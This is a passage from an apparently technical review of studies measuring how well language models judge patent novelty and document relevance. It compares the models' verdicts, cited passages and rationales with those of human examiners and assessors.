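In *Is It Novel and Why?*, Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026) tested models on this comparison using FiNE-Patents, their collection of 3,658 claims from EPO files. The files contain search opinions, in which examiners explain their first objections to an application. An examiner who finds that a claim is not new often repeats it in the opinion and notes after each feature which passages of the earlier document disclose it. Examiners rejected half of the claims in the collection in this way, and the EPO granted the other half after the applicant had amended them. Each claim comes with the document that the examiner considered closest, and these documents average about 11,700 words. The claims have 6.2 features on average, and all come from computing, speech processing, telecommunications or imaging.

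The models had three tasks, each with its own answer key:

- Find the passages that disclose each feature. The key is the examiner's references, for 932 rejected claims.
- Identify the features that the document does not disclose. The key is the wording that the applicant added before grant, for 912 granted claims, since applicants usually add limits to get past a novelty objection.
- Decide whether the claim is novel. The key is whether it is the rejected or the granted version, for 1,844 claims.

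The scores for passages and features are F1 scores, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the examiner cites two paragraphs for a feature and the model cites four, including one of those two, precision is 25%, recall is 50% and F1 is 33%.

Knappich and colleagues compared two workflows. In the single-step workflow, the model gets the claim and the whole document and returns the passages, a finding for each feature and the verdict in one response. The hierarchical workflow is closer to an examiner's procedure. It splits the claim into features, then calls the model once per feature to find passages, decide whether they disclose the feature and write a short summary. In a final call, the model gets the claim, the passages it found and its summaries, and returns the verdict. The hierarchical workflow uses more than seven times as much input text as the single-step one.

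| Model and workflow | Passage F1, per feature | Novel-feature F1 | Claim accuracy | Claims called novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, single-step | 14.7 | 38.6 | 61.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, hierarchical | 14.9 | 53.7 | 57.9% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, single-step | 19.2 | 44.7 | 69.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hierarchical | 20.9 | 59.7 | 63.3% | 30.2% |

The researchers used models with downloadable weights because patent offices can run them without sending confidential applications to an outside company. The figures therefore don't cover the strongest closed models of 2026.

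The models were weakest at citing the right passages. At its best, Qwen3.5-397B found 39.1% of the passages that the examiner had cited for a feature, and only 17.0% of the passages it cited were among the examiner's. It still did about twice as well as a search by similarity of meaning (F1 of 10.6). Examining features one at a time helped most with finding what was new. With the hierarchical workflow, the 30-billion-parameter model beat the 397-billion-parameter model working in a single step (53.7 against 44.7).

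### Better on features, worse on verdicts

The hierarchical workflow improved both models' feature findings but made their verdicts less accurate. Qwen3.5-397B's verdict accuracy fell from 69.1% to 63.3%. In this workflow it flagged, on average, 81.8% of the wording that applicants had added to the granted claims, so it must have reported a feature missing from the prior art in at least that share of the claims. One missing feature is enough to make a claim novel, but the published accuracy and the share of claims the model called novel together imply that it declared only about 43% of the granted claims novel. In more than a third of the granted claims, therefore, the model reported a missing feature and still concluded that the claim was not novel. Overruling some findings may have been justified, since nearly half of the wording the model flagged was not new, but in these cases the findings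 supported the correct verdict.

Qwen3-30B, by contrast, called more claims novel when it used the feature summaries it had written. Knappich and colleagues ran its final decision with and without these summaries. Adding them raised the share of claims it called novel from 75.3% to 88.5% and lowered its accuracy from 61.5% to 57.9%. These figures imply that it passed about 64% of the rejected claims as novel without the summaries and about 80% with them. The researchers suggest that the summaries introduce noise or bias. One possible source is the arithmetic above, since each separate examination is another chance to report a gap by mistake, and one false report is enough to make a claim seem novel. This can't fully explain the result, because the larger model called fewer claims novel in the hierarchical workflow.

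The summaries are also the part a human examiner would be most likely to read, because they are short and cover every feature. If they lead the model that wrote them to a worse verdict, they might do the same to a person, although this study included no human readers.

When the researchers replaced Qwen3-30B's retrieved passages with the examiner's own references, its accuracy was practically unchanged at 61.6%. In PatRe, having the right references also made little difference to the decisions in drafted office actions. The references in FiNE-Patents point to the exact passages, so the difficulty must lie in judging what those passages disclose or in turning the findings into a verdict.

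### Right verdicts without the prior art

A classifier that wasn't given the earlier document was more accurate on the claim verdict than all the language models that were given it. Knappich and colleagues trained BERT, a small older language model, on the text of the claims alone, and it classified 75.2% of the test claims correctly. The best model given the document, Qwen3.5-397B, reached 70.7% when the researchers combined several of its answers.

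Without the earlier document, BERT can only have relied on traces that amendment leaves in the text of a claim. The researchers had already removed the two most obvious ones. Applicants lengthen claims to narrow them, so the researchers balanced the lengths of rejected and granted claims. They also deleted the reference numerals that link a claim to the drawings, because granted claims averaged 12.1 of these and claims as filed only 0.3. A simpler classifier that they could inspect still reached 66.3%, using expressions such as "wherein" and "characterized", the technical field, the number of features and the punctuation.

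Anyone could attach fluent explanations to BERT's answers. Three quarters of the answers would be right, so a reader who judged the explanations by the accuracy of the answers would come to trust the system, even though the earlier document had not influenced any of its answers.

The Qwen models don't seem to have used the same shortcuts. Knappich and colleagues put together 278 claims that BERT had got wrong, half of them novel. In a single step, Qwen3.5-397B scored 65.1% on these, not far below its usual 69.1%, and Qwen3-30B scored slightly better than usual. Qwen3-30B also made some use of the prior art, since its accuracy on the full test dropped from 61.4% to 53.7% without it. The researchers also cite the Qwen models' negative agreement with BERT on the 278 claims, but this adds no evidence, because BERT is wrong about all of them and any model that is right more than half the time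 must disagree with it on most of them.

### Twenty explanations read by hand

F1 scores don't show what a wrong explanation looks like, but *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (Ikoma and Mitamura, 2025) examines some. The cases were US data-processing applications from 2014 and 2015, and the models received each claim with the paragraphs that the examiner had cited against its original version. The best configuration, Llama 3 70B with two worked examples and an instruction to explain before deciding, was right in 62.4% of cases. It recognised 92% of the novel claims but only 33% of those that weren't novel.

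The researchers drew 20 answers at random from this configuration. Fourteen verdicts were right. For eight of the claims, the examiner had found every feature in the cited text. The model called six of these novel, and these were its only errors. None of the 20 explanations included anything invented. Ikoma and Mitamura attribute three of the errors to content that the cited text only implied, two to a failure to take in the whole text and one to a correspondence the model didn't recognise.

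In one case, the claim covered a memory system in which a control unit creates parity (extra data used to detect errors) and stores it. The cited text described moving data from working memory to a register and never mentioned parity. The examiner held that the text implied it, but the model missed the implication and classified the claim as novel. An explanation that the text never mentions parity would be literally true, and most readers would accept it. Only someone who knew how such memory works could judge whether the text implied parity.

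In another case, the model's verdict was correct, but its explanation missed a match that the examiner had found. The claim included a "latent modification instruction" within a transaction. The cited text described instructions with a "speculative instruction prefix", which the examiner had treated as an example of the claimed instruction. The model's verdict of "novel" was still right because the applicant had since amended the claim. The paper does not say whether the explanation also identified what the amendment had added.

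Ikoma and Mitamura found the opposite mismatch while writing the prompt. With the labels "Novel" and "Non-Novel", models frequently gave a suitable explanation and then chose the wrong label. To prevent this, the researchers renamed "Non-Novel" to "Found".

The researchers conclude that the explanations are accurate enough to help a reader understand how a claim relates to the prior art. That is fair for the 12 novel claims in the sample, where they judged 11 of the explanations reasonable. But in six of the eight cases where the claim should have been rejected, the model's explanation supported the wrong verdict. The sample is small, the model dates from 2024, and the researchers don't report hiding the correct answers from whoever read the explanations. Llama 3 70B's errors were mostly failures to recognise real matches, the opposite of the error in the bicycle lamp rationale, which accepted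 a loose match.

### Examiners' decision trails

*PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tests finding evidence separately from judging it. The dataset covers 8,143 US applications from 2015 to 2024 and includes the original claims, the cited patents, the first rejection with its reasons, the final claims and the notice of allowance. In one test, a model saw a rejected claim and five paragraphs from a cited patent and had to pick the one the examiner had used. GPT-4o picked it 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

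In another test, the models received the paragraphs the examiner had cited, then had to allow the claim, reject it for lack of novelty or reject it as obvious. The score is the average F1 score across the three answers. Random answers scored 32.3, GPT-4o scored 34.7 at best, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 45.4 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Some models gave nearly the same answer every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, answering without written reasoning, recognised 92% of the claims that lacked novelty but only 2.5% of those the examiner had allowed.

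Knappich and colleagues later trained a simple classifier on the claim text from this test. It scored 41 without any prior art, higher than every language model that Lim and colleagues had prompted except Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning. Lim and colleagues had also trained three small models on examiners' decisions, which raised the models' scores from 15–29 to 48–52. Some of that gain may come from the same clues in the claims that the classifier used.

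Lim and colleagues also used the decision trails to compare the models' reasons with the examiners'. The similarity was not high, though they report that greater similarity tended to go with higher scores. That pattern is hard to see across the 12 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's reasons shared the most wording with the examiners', but its verdicts scored 31.8, slightly below chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best verdicts but ranked tenth for shared wording. Similarity to the examiner's wording was also a poor guide to the quality of PatRe's drafts.

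In 2024, Chikkamath and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Gemini nine paragraphs from an earlier document. The European search report had cited three of them, and most of the other six came from just before or after those three. ChatGPT's first choice was a cited paragraph in 27 of 49 cases, and Gemini's was in 24. The best of three programs that simply compared sentence meanings chose a cited paragraph first in 26. The researchers report that ChatGPT outperformed these programs, but on first choices it led the best of them by only one case.

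In October 2026, Hu and colleagues included 30 claim-charting cases in PatentAgentBench. A claim chart is a table that lists each feature of a patent claim beside the evidence for it. Patent experts had marked the correct evidence word by word. Most of the agents were better at identifying the features than at matching them to the right evidence, so current agents can still produce a chart that lists the correct features but cites the wrong evidence.

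### How far to trust the examiners' citations

All these scores treat the examiner as right. But examiners can overlook passages, and once they have found one that discloses a feature, they have little reason to list the others. A model may therefore lose points for citing an equally good paragraph.

Knappich and colleagues found that the choice of record greatly affects which passages count as correct. Besides the search opinion, the EPO publishes a search report, a shorter list of documents and passages that earlier researchers often used as an answer key. Only 19% of the passages cited in the reports also appeared in the references from the opinions. The other 81% are not necessarily examiners' errors, because the reports often pool passages for several claims, and examiners merge ranges to save space, writing "10–20" where the opinion has "10–13, 16–18, 20". In that example, 8 of the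 11 paragraphs would still match, so pooling or much broader ranges must account for most of the gap.

An examiner's search report would have a precision of 19% if it were scored against the opinion as a model's answer. Qwen3.5-397B's passages, pooled over all the features of a claim, had a precision of 20.7%. This doesn't mean the model equals an examiner, because the report also covers other claims. But precision can be this low when two lists serve different purposes, even if neither contains a mistake. The same doubt applies to the 2024 test, which took its correct answers from search reports, where a paragraph may count as "cited" only because it falls inside a merged range.

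To allow for missing citations, Knappich and colleagues also calculated scores that give partial credit for passages worded like those the examiner cited. Qwen3.5-397B's passage F1 rose from 20.9 to 44.1. But the score for randomly picked passages also rose, from 2.2 to 22.4, so much of the increase comes from vocabulary used throughout the document. The model's true F1 is probably higher than 20.9, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

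Experts also disagree about whole documents. For Helmers, Horn and colleagues (2019), in *Automating the search for a patent's prior art*, a patent attorney judged 450 pairs of documents without knowing which ones the official record linked. Each pair consisted of one of ten US medical patents and a possible piece of prior art:

| | Cited in the record | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney: relevant | 65 | 18 |
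| Attorney: not relevant | 86 | 281 |

She considered only 43% of the cited documents relevant, and the record contained 78% of the documents she considered relevant. Cohen's kappa is about 0.42. One document missing from the record described a rigid bar screwed to the spine, as the patent did, but used more abstract names for its parts.

The 86 documents she rejected are weak evidence against examiners, because US applicants must disclose background documents they know of, and these end up in the same list. The 18 omissions are more serious, although they rest on the opinion of one attorney, who may have been wrong. Even the contents of a rejection can be unclear. When groups of three patent professionals checked the data for PANORAMA, all three agreed in 91% of cases on whether the examiner had rejected a claim, but in only 70% on which patents the examiner had cited.

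Unreliable citations therefore account for some of the measured error in passages and documents, but much less of the error in verdicts. Suppose a share *e* of the claim labels in FiNE-Patents is wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. A model with true accuracy *a* would then have a measured accuracy of *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. If 5% of the labels were wrong, Qwen3.5-397B's measured accuracy of 69.1% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 71%. Its true accuracy could be 95% only if 29% of the labels were wrong. That is hard to believe, because at least three examiners at the patent office decide jointly on each application, as Knappich and colleagues point out.

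Nobody has measured how well a team of examiners would do on the same claims. Ikoma and Mitamura give a small hint of how hard the task is. One of them judged 20 of their cases from the claim and the cited paragraphs, without the drawings and full documents that an examiner has, and got 12 right. The score was 13 from the claims alone.

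## Web, news and encyclopaedia search: wrong labels with good reasons, right labels with wrong passages

Patent examiners apply an unusually strict criterion, whereas assessors in web, news and encyclopaedia search only have to decide whether a text would help someone with a given question. Models still accept many texts that these assessors reject, and can give sensible-sounding reasons for accepting them.

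### A headline about medical breakthroughs

勝野, 奥川 and colleagues (2026), in *非関連度スコアを用いた pointwiseリランキング手法の検証*, give an example from news search. The researchers, who work at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, were looking for documents on which GPT-4o-mini's relevance scores were far from the human labels. The query was the headline "Future medical breakthroughs may come from an unexpected industry". The article was about American teaching hospitals. It argued that they make medical discoveries possible but face financial and political threats, and it described their partnerships with drug and biotechnology companies. The human label was 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, but GPT-4o-mini gave the article 2 out of 3. Its rationale has three steps:

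1. The article discusses how academic medical centres foster medical discoveries.
2. This fits the idea of "future breakthroughs potentially emerging from various industries".
3. The article "lacks a direct connection to unexpected industries" outside traditional medicine.

The first step is true. The second fails because it replaces "an unexpected industry" with "various industries", which drops the one condition that separates this query from any other about medical progress. People expect medical breakthroughs from teaching hospitals and drug companies. The third step is also true and should have lowered the score, because the prompt defined a 2 as meeting the information need "meaningfully" and a 1 as touching the topic only superficially. The gap appears in this rationale, but only as a minor reservation, whereas the bicycle lamp rationale had no mention of the missing feature.

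GPT-4o-mini gave the article 2 or 3 every time, even with different prompts. The researchers also calculated a finer score by multiplying each label by the probability the model assigned to it and adding the results. This score averaged 2.94 out of 3 over ten runs, so on average the model put at least 94% of its probability on the top label. The researchers asked only for a number in those runs, and the rationale comes from a separate response, so it can't show how the model arrived at those scores.

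When the researchers had the same model rate how *unrelated* the article was, it gave 3 out of 3, meaning completely unrelated. Its rationale was that the article was mainly about the challenges facing academic medical centres and did not mention potential breakthroughs or unexpected industries. This conflicts with its earlier rationale, which described the article as being about medical discoveries. Each rationale looks acceptable alone, as do the contradictory answers that Arcuschin and colleagues collected.

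勝野 and colleagues propose ranking documents by the answer to this reversed question. It significantly improved GPT-4o-mini's rankings on three of ten test collections. With Llama 3.1 8B it improved one and made five worse. The researchers believe that the reversed question corrects overrating, but on one collection, DBPedia, it led GPT-4o-mini to give higher scores to relevant and irrelevant documents alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error rose from 0.180 to 0.277 for documents with the lowest human label, which can only be overrated. The error fell from 0.169 to 0.085 for documents with the highest label, which can only be underrated. The teaching-hospital case therefore isn't typical of DBPedia.

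Assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, made the human label in that case for TREC, its long-running series of search evaluations. The task is to find articles that give important context or background to a news story. *TREC 2018 News Track Overview* (Soboroff, Huang and Harman, 2018) gives the scale, on which 0 means "little or no useful background information" for someone reading the original story. The collection is part of *BEIR* (2021), a set of search tests. BEIR uses the 2019 edition, which kept the task with minor updates, according to NIST's *Overview*.

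GPT-4o-mini instead judged whether the text could directly or indirectly answer the query. It saw only the headline, so it could not know which industry the story was about. The 2018 rules also made every opinion piece non-relevant. If the teaching-hospital article was an opinion piece, as its argument suggests it may have been, that alone could explain the 0.

A change of criterion can alter many labels. In 2018, after assessors rejected 2,155 articles as irrelevant to a topic, NIST staff judged them again as background for a particular story and found 360 useful, about one in six. One reported the crash of a Mars lander, which is irrelevant to the topic "protect Earth from asteroids" but is good background for a story about Europe paying for a Mars rover and not for asteroid protection. Some disagreement between models and assessors therefore comes from applying different criteria. That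 doesn't justify GPT-4o-mini's rationale, because its third step states that the article lacks the content promised in the headline.

### How often models overrate

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured overrating in two TREC collections from 2019 and 2020. The collections contain short web passages that assessors had labelled from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Four small models with downloadable weights labelled the same passages, once on the four-point scale and once with a yes or no. For the yes-or-no comparison, a human label of 2 or 3 counted as relevant.

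| Model | Graded label too high (2019 / 2020) | Graded label too low | Yes-or-no kappa | Yes-or-no precision (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 47.0% / 44.6% | 10.3% / 6.6% | 0.42 / 0.34 | 50% / 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.7% / 51.1% | 12.2% / 8.0% | 0.30 / 0.27 | 46% / 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2% / 55.1% | 10.5% / 7.5% | 0.37 / 0.29 | 48% / 32% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.8% / 66.5% | 8.4% / 5.4% | 0.25 / 0.16 | 38% / 22% |

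The last column follows from the published error rates and kappa, which imply that assessors marked about 27% of the passages relevant in 2019 and 15% in 2020. Even the best model, Qwen, was therefore correct on only half of the passages it accepted in 2019 and a third in 2020. If these models had written a rationale for every passage they accepted, at least half of the rationales would have explained why a passage was relevant when the assessor had judged that it was not.

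The models seldom gave a non-relevant passage the top label, but they often called it slightly or moderately relevant, as GPT-4o-mini did with the teaching hospitals. Yu and colleagues conclude that this inflation is systematic bias rather than random error. The imbalance in the table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any mistake on a passage that humans labelled 0, even a random one, counts as overrating.

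The researchers also had the models choose the better of two passages, which avoids this problem. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the model's choice changed. Qwen tied on 45% of the 2019 pairs. Across the four models, nearly a third of the comparisons between one of the best passages and a non-relevant one ended in a tie, meaning the model failed to tell them apart. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases. Yu and colleagues treat the ties as a form of overrating, but a model that changes its answer with the order may instead be favouring the first or second position.

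The models were about as confident when they wrongly accepted a passage as when they rightly accepted one. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its own label. For Qwen in 2019, it averaged 0.977 for rightly accepted passages and 0.976 for wrongly accepted ones. Gemma was slightly more confident when it was wrong (0.987 when right, 0.989 when wrong). The widest gap was Llama's in 2020 (0.908 when right, 0.870 when wrong). Showing this probability beside each rationale in a search tool would not help readers pick out the bad ones.

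Results from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. But agreement with assessors was also low in a more open test. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports on 36 sets of automatic relevance judgements from five research groups. Each query described an information need in several sentences, and the best submissions reached agreement of 0.30 to 0.34 with the human assessors. These figures don't show whether the systems were too generous or too strict.

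### Words borrowed from the query

One suspected cause of overrating is that models respond to the query's own words. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024), Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues had nine models label 4,222 web passages. The larger models mostly agreed with assessors about as well as people agree with one another, but their "relevant" labels were less reliable than their "non-relevant" ones. With a prompt that asked how useful the passage would be for writing a report, 88% of GPT-4o's "non-relevant" labels were right, compared with 63% of its "relevant" labels.

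The researchers read the wrongly accepted passages and found that many contained the query's words but no useful information. For the query "business architect role definition", GPT-4 accepted a passage that contains questions about what a business architect does, what the career path is and which certifications exist, but no answers.

The researchers then made nonsense passages by drawing 100 words at random from a collection of English texts and inserting the query somewhere in the middle. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, was never fooled by them. When the researchers inserted the query into real but non-relevant passages, GPT-4o's average label was only 0.16 out of 3, compared with 1.39 for Cohere's Command-R. Alaofi and colleagues add that word matches influence human judges too.

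Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a refinement that separates words from meaning. They took passages that both the assessors and the model considered non-relevant, and put one new sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", there were three versions:

| Inserted sentence | Query's words? | Answers the query? | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that these orange cyprinids keep getting larger throughout life | No | Yes | Mostly rose to 1 or 2, rarely to 3 |
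| States that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | Yes | No | Rose for some models, including Gemma, but stayed mostly at 0 for Qwen |
| Repeats the query | Yes | No | Rose to 3 for most passages with Gemma, far less for Mistral and Qwen |

Gemma gave the sentence about word grouping roughly as much credit as the one that answers the question. Such a model could correctly explain that the passage mentions goldfish and growth. Qwen, the largest of the four, mostly ignored the uninformative sentence, so the weakness varies a lot even among small models.

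Passage length also affects the labels. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and lengthen passages without changing their meaning. All four models gave the shortened passages lower labels. Lengthening raised the labels of passages that had scored low, but sometimes lowered those of passages that had scored high. Gemini also checked whether the meaning had stayed the same, so some shortened passages may have lost relevant details. Rewriting passages in the active or passive voice produced nearly identical results.

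### Wikipedia articles with the relevant text highlighted

None of these experiments recorded which part of a passage the assessor had found useful, but INEX, a series of search evaluations, did. For its 2009 and 2010 collections, assessors read Wikipedia articles and highlighted "all, and only, relevant text" for each query. The pipeline in *LLMs as Assessors*, described earlier, uses these collections, with 120 queries and 10,329 relevant articles, to test a model's label and its extracted passages separately.

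The researchers first asked three models whether each article was relevant. For comparison they added non-relevant articles from different depths of a ranking that combined the results of all the search systems in the original evaluations. Those near the top resemble relevant articles most closely. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Relevant articles (2009 / 2010) | Non-relevant, ranks 1–100 | Non-relevant, ranks 700–800 |
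|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% / 93.8% | 30.1% / 29.6% | 47.8% / 45.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.0% / 72.1% | 77.6% / 79.6% | 88.3% / 89.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.8% / 63.5% | 80.6% / 83.3% | 89.7% / 90.5% |

Llama accepted more than 90% of the relevant articles, but also about 70% of the non-relevant ones near the top of the ranking, where random guessing would have accepted about half. The two GPT models made the opposite mistake and rejected between 28% and 43% of the relevant articles. But GPT-4o-mini overrated the teaching-hospital article, so whether a model overrates or underrates relevance depends on the task and the prompt as well as on the model.

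### Do shared words explain the errors?

The INEX results seem to conflict with the earlier findings about query words. For the non-relevant articles at ranks 1 to 100, the researchers compared Llama's estimated probability of relevance with the article's BM25 score. This standard formula scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, with extra weight for rare words and a correction for length. The rank correlation was only 0.26 for 2009 and 0.28 for 2010. The researchers conclude that, contrary to what Alaofi and colleagues found, the false positives are not strongly associated with the presence of query terms.

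The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem. Articles usually reach the top 100 partly because they share words with the query, so their BM25 scores probably vary less than those of randomly selected articles, and a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. The studies also used texts of very different lengths, and one inserted sentence makes up much more of a short web passage than of a Wikipedia article. The difference was also modest among the naturally occurring passages in the 2024 study. Those that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it rightly rejected.

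Inserting the query changes nothing else about the passage, so it shows that the query's words can raise a label. But the INEX correlation shows that, for one small model, ordinary differences in word overlap explain little about which of the top-ranked non-relevant articles it accepts. A filter for keyword-stuffed pages would therefore remove some of the wrong labels but probably leave most of them. For instance, GPT-4o-mini's second step about the teaching hospitals depended more on a loose reading of "unexpected industry" than on repeated words.

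### Which passages the models picked

In the second stage, the models received only articles that assessors had judged relevant, and had to copy out the relevant text. The prompt included six worked examples. The researchers tried three sets of these, with short, medium and long articles, and compared each extract with the assessor's highlighting character by character. Precision and recall here therefore refer to amounts of text, not numbers of documents or passages. The averages per article varied with the set of examples:

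| Model | Collection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2009 | 50.5–56.3% | 61.0–70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2010 | 45.7–51.7% | 59.6–69.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2009 | 57.8–61.9% | 66.6–80.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2010 | 52.8–61.4% | 70.2–83.6% |

Even with the best set of examples, an average of about 38% of the text GPT-4.1-mini copied out was text the assessor hadn't marked. These scores are much higher than those for finding an examiner's passages in FiNE-Patents, but the task is also easier, since the relevant text can fill most of an article. In one article, which the paper uses to explain the file format, the assessor had highlighted 49,158 of 58,542 bytes. Copying out that entire article would score 84% for precision and 100% for recall.

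Llama came close to this strategy. With the examples that gave it the best recall, it extracted more than half of the article in 81% of cases in the 2009 collection, so its recall of 70.6% is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4.1-mini was more selective, but with the same examples its extracts were longer than the assessor's highlighting for 72% of the articles in the 2010 collection.

The models had most trouble when the relevant text was a small part of a long article, and Llama's precision tended to drop in such cases. Both models also did worse when the relevant text was scattered over several places. For the 2009 collection, GPT-4.1-mini's precision averaged 61.6% when the assessor had highlighted a single passage and 49.5% when there were several. People are most likely to want a model's help with long articles that contain little relevant text, because that text takes the most effort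 to find by hand.

The researchers also collected the articles on which neither model had exceeded 20% precision with any set of examples. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 6% to 8% on these in both collections. GPT-4o-mini reached between 15% and 25%, and up to 34% when the worked examples came from queries whose relevant text made up a small proportion of each article. GPT-4o-mini's advantage is partly due to the researchers choosing articles on which the other two models had failed. But the better examples also raised its precision on the same articles, which suggests that a developer can teach a model to be more selective. Even at 34% precision, the assessor hadn't highlighted about two thirds of the text it extracted.

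Sometimes GPT-4.1-mini returned no passage and replied that there was no relevant information. In the 2009 collection this happened with 19, 173 or 340 of the 4,858 articles, depending on the examples, although an assessor had highlighted text in every article. A reader would have to search the whole article to find out that this reply was wrong.

### Genuine quotations that do not support the verdict

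Nearly all the text that GPT-4.1-mini extracted for the 2009 collection came from the source articles. Of its 14,574 extracts, 89% contained fewer than 100 characters that were not in the article, and 70% contained fewer than ten. The matching method allowed gaps, so an extract stitched together from separate sentences could also count as verbatim. Still, invented text was clearly not the main problem. A program that checked whether each quotation appears in its source would have accepted most of these extracts, including much of the text that the assessor had left out.

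An extract can have low precision because it surrounds the right sentences with unnecessary ones or because it comes from the wrong part of the article. Padding wastes the reader's time, but the reader still finds the evidence. The long extracts show that padding was common, and the articles with precision near zero show that models also picked the wrong part. When a model picks the wrong part, the verdict "relevant" is correct and the quotation is genuine, but the quotation doesn't show why the article is relevant. Someone who reads only the extract might reject a useful article or accept it for a reason that doesn't hold.

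A quotation can also match the topic but miss the criterion. One INEX query asked for images of sunflowers painted by Vincent van Gogh and specified that only images counted, but the models received the articles as plain text. An accurate sentence about the paintings would be on topic but would not meet the criterion. GPT-4.1-mini's best precision on this query was 49.7% and Llama's was 24.6%. The business-architect passage has a similar flaw, since any sentence quoted from it would be genuine and full of the query's words but would not answer the query.

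People also disagree about where a relevant passage begins and ends, and there is little information about how closely two INEX assessors would have matched. Some of the 38% in the INEX figures may therefore be text that another assessor would have highlighted. Such disagreement can't account for the articles on which every attempt by two models scored below 20%, unless the assessors had marked the wrong text.

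The test also left out the non-relevant articles that Llama had accepted, where a misleading quotation would do the most harm. In practice, a model would extract passages from every article it accepted, and Llama accepted about 70% of the top-ranked non-relevant ones. Any passage copied from these would have been a genuine quotation from an article in which the assessor had found nothing to highlight.

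## Does asking for reasons improve the judgement?

In the Wikipedia test, the models had to quote from articles that assessors had already judged relevant, so the quotations couldn't change the label. Many developers instead ask a model for its reason before its judgement, hoping that having to justify the judgement will improve it. Writing out intermediate steps improves language models' answers to many mathematics problems. Researchers have tested whether it also improves relevance judgements by having the same models judge the same documents with and without written reasons.

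### Audit rules in Brazil

In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on the regulations of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. They drew 46 queries, such as "code of ethics", from the most common searches on the court's search engine and paired each with up to about 20 documents, for a total of 812 pairs. Four of the court's auditors, who knew the collection well, independently graded the documents as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2).

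The auditors all gave the same grade to only 54% of the pairs. For another 18%, at least one auditor chose "relevant" and another chose "irrelevant". One query was simply "rules of procedure". The court has such rules, its training institute has its own, and later regulations amend both. Nobody had told the auditors what the searcher wanted, so one auditor could reasonably accept all these documents and another could accept only the court's own rules.

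Three models then graded the same pairs: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Sabiazinho-4, which specialises in Brazilian Portuguese. A simple prompt asked only for the grade, and a rationale prompt asked for an explanation and then the grade. Both prompts included the same grading rules and warned that a document isn't relevant if it merely mentions similar terms. The researchers treated each of the six combinations of model and prompt as a separate annotator. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a two-grade disagreement counts four times as much as a one-grade disagreement.

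| Who is compared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two auditors | 0.55–0.73 |
| Two model annotators | 0.63–0.91 |
| An auditor and a model annotator | 0.32–0.53 |

Any two model annotators agreed with each other more than either did with any auditor. The highest agreement, 0.91, was between GPT-5-mini's grades under its two prompts, so asking this model for a reason hardly changed its grades. The agreement among models doesn't mean they were right, because they shared a bias. All six called fewer documents irrelevant than any auditor did.

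The rationale prompt did not remove this bias, which also appears in general web search:

| Model | Average error (simple → rationale) | Irrelevant documents recognised | Match with the auditors' ranking of search systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.08 → +0.18 | 77% → 76% | 0.81 → 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.47 → +0.45 | 51% → 53% | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | +0.47 → +0.52 | 62% → 48% | 0.87 → 0.92 |

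The average error is the model's grade minus the auditors' mean grade. The next column covers the 360 documents that the auditors unanimously called irrelevant. When asked for a rationale, Sabiazinho-4 graded more than half of these as at least partially relevant. The rationale prompt did help DeepSeek-V3.2 somewhat, raising the share of the 66 unanimously relevant documents it recognised from 71% to 82%.

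### The same bias, but a better comparison of search systems

Search researchers mostly collect relevance labels to find out which search system works best, and the last column of the table covers this use. Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 systems using the auditors' averaged grades, then again using each model's grades, and compared the two rankings. For this comparison they scored the systems with nDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant documents in the top ten results, and more credit for higher grades and higher positions.

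They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the number of pairs of systems in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs. Fifteen systems make 105 pairs, so a tau of 0.81 means that about ten pairs are in opposite orders, and 0.92 means about four. Rankings are commonly treated as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9. All three models reached this with the rationale prompt, but only GPT-5-mini did with the simple one. The rationale prompt improved the match in eight of twelve comparisons across the study's four measures of search quality, left it unchanged in three and worsened it in one.

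A judge can be strongly biased and still rank systems correctly. Suppose system A returns three relevant documents in its top ten and system B returns two. A judge that accepts every relevant document and half of the others credits A with 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 relevant documents and B with 2 + 4 = 6. Both counts are far too high, but A is still ahead. Its lead has shrunk from 1 to 0.5, however, so a little randomness in which irrelevant documents the judge accepts could reverse the order. This may be why the models' grades were less reliable for precision and recall in the top ten, which ignore position (tau was between 0.77 and 0.87).

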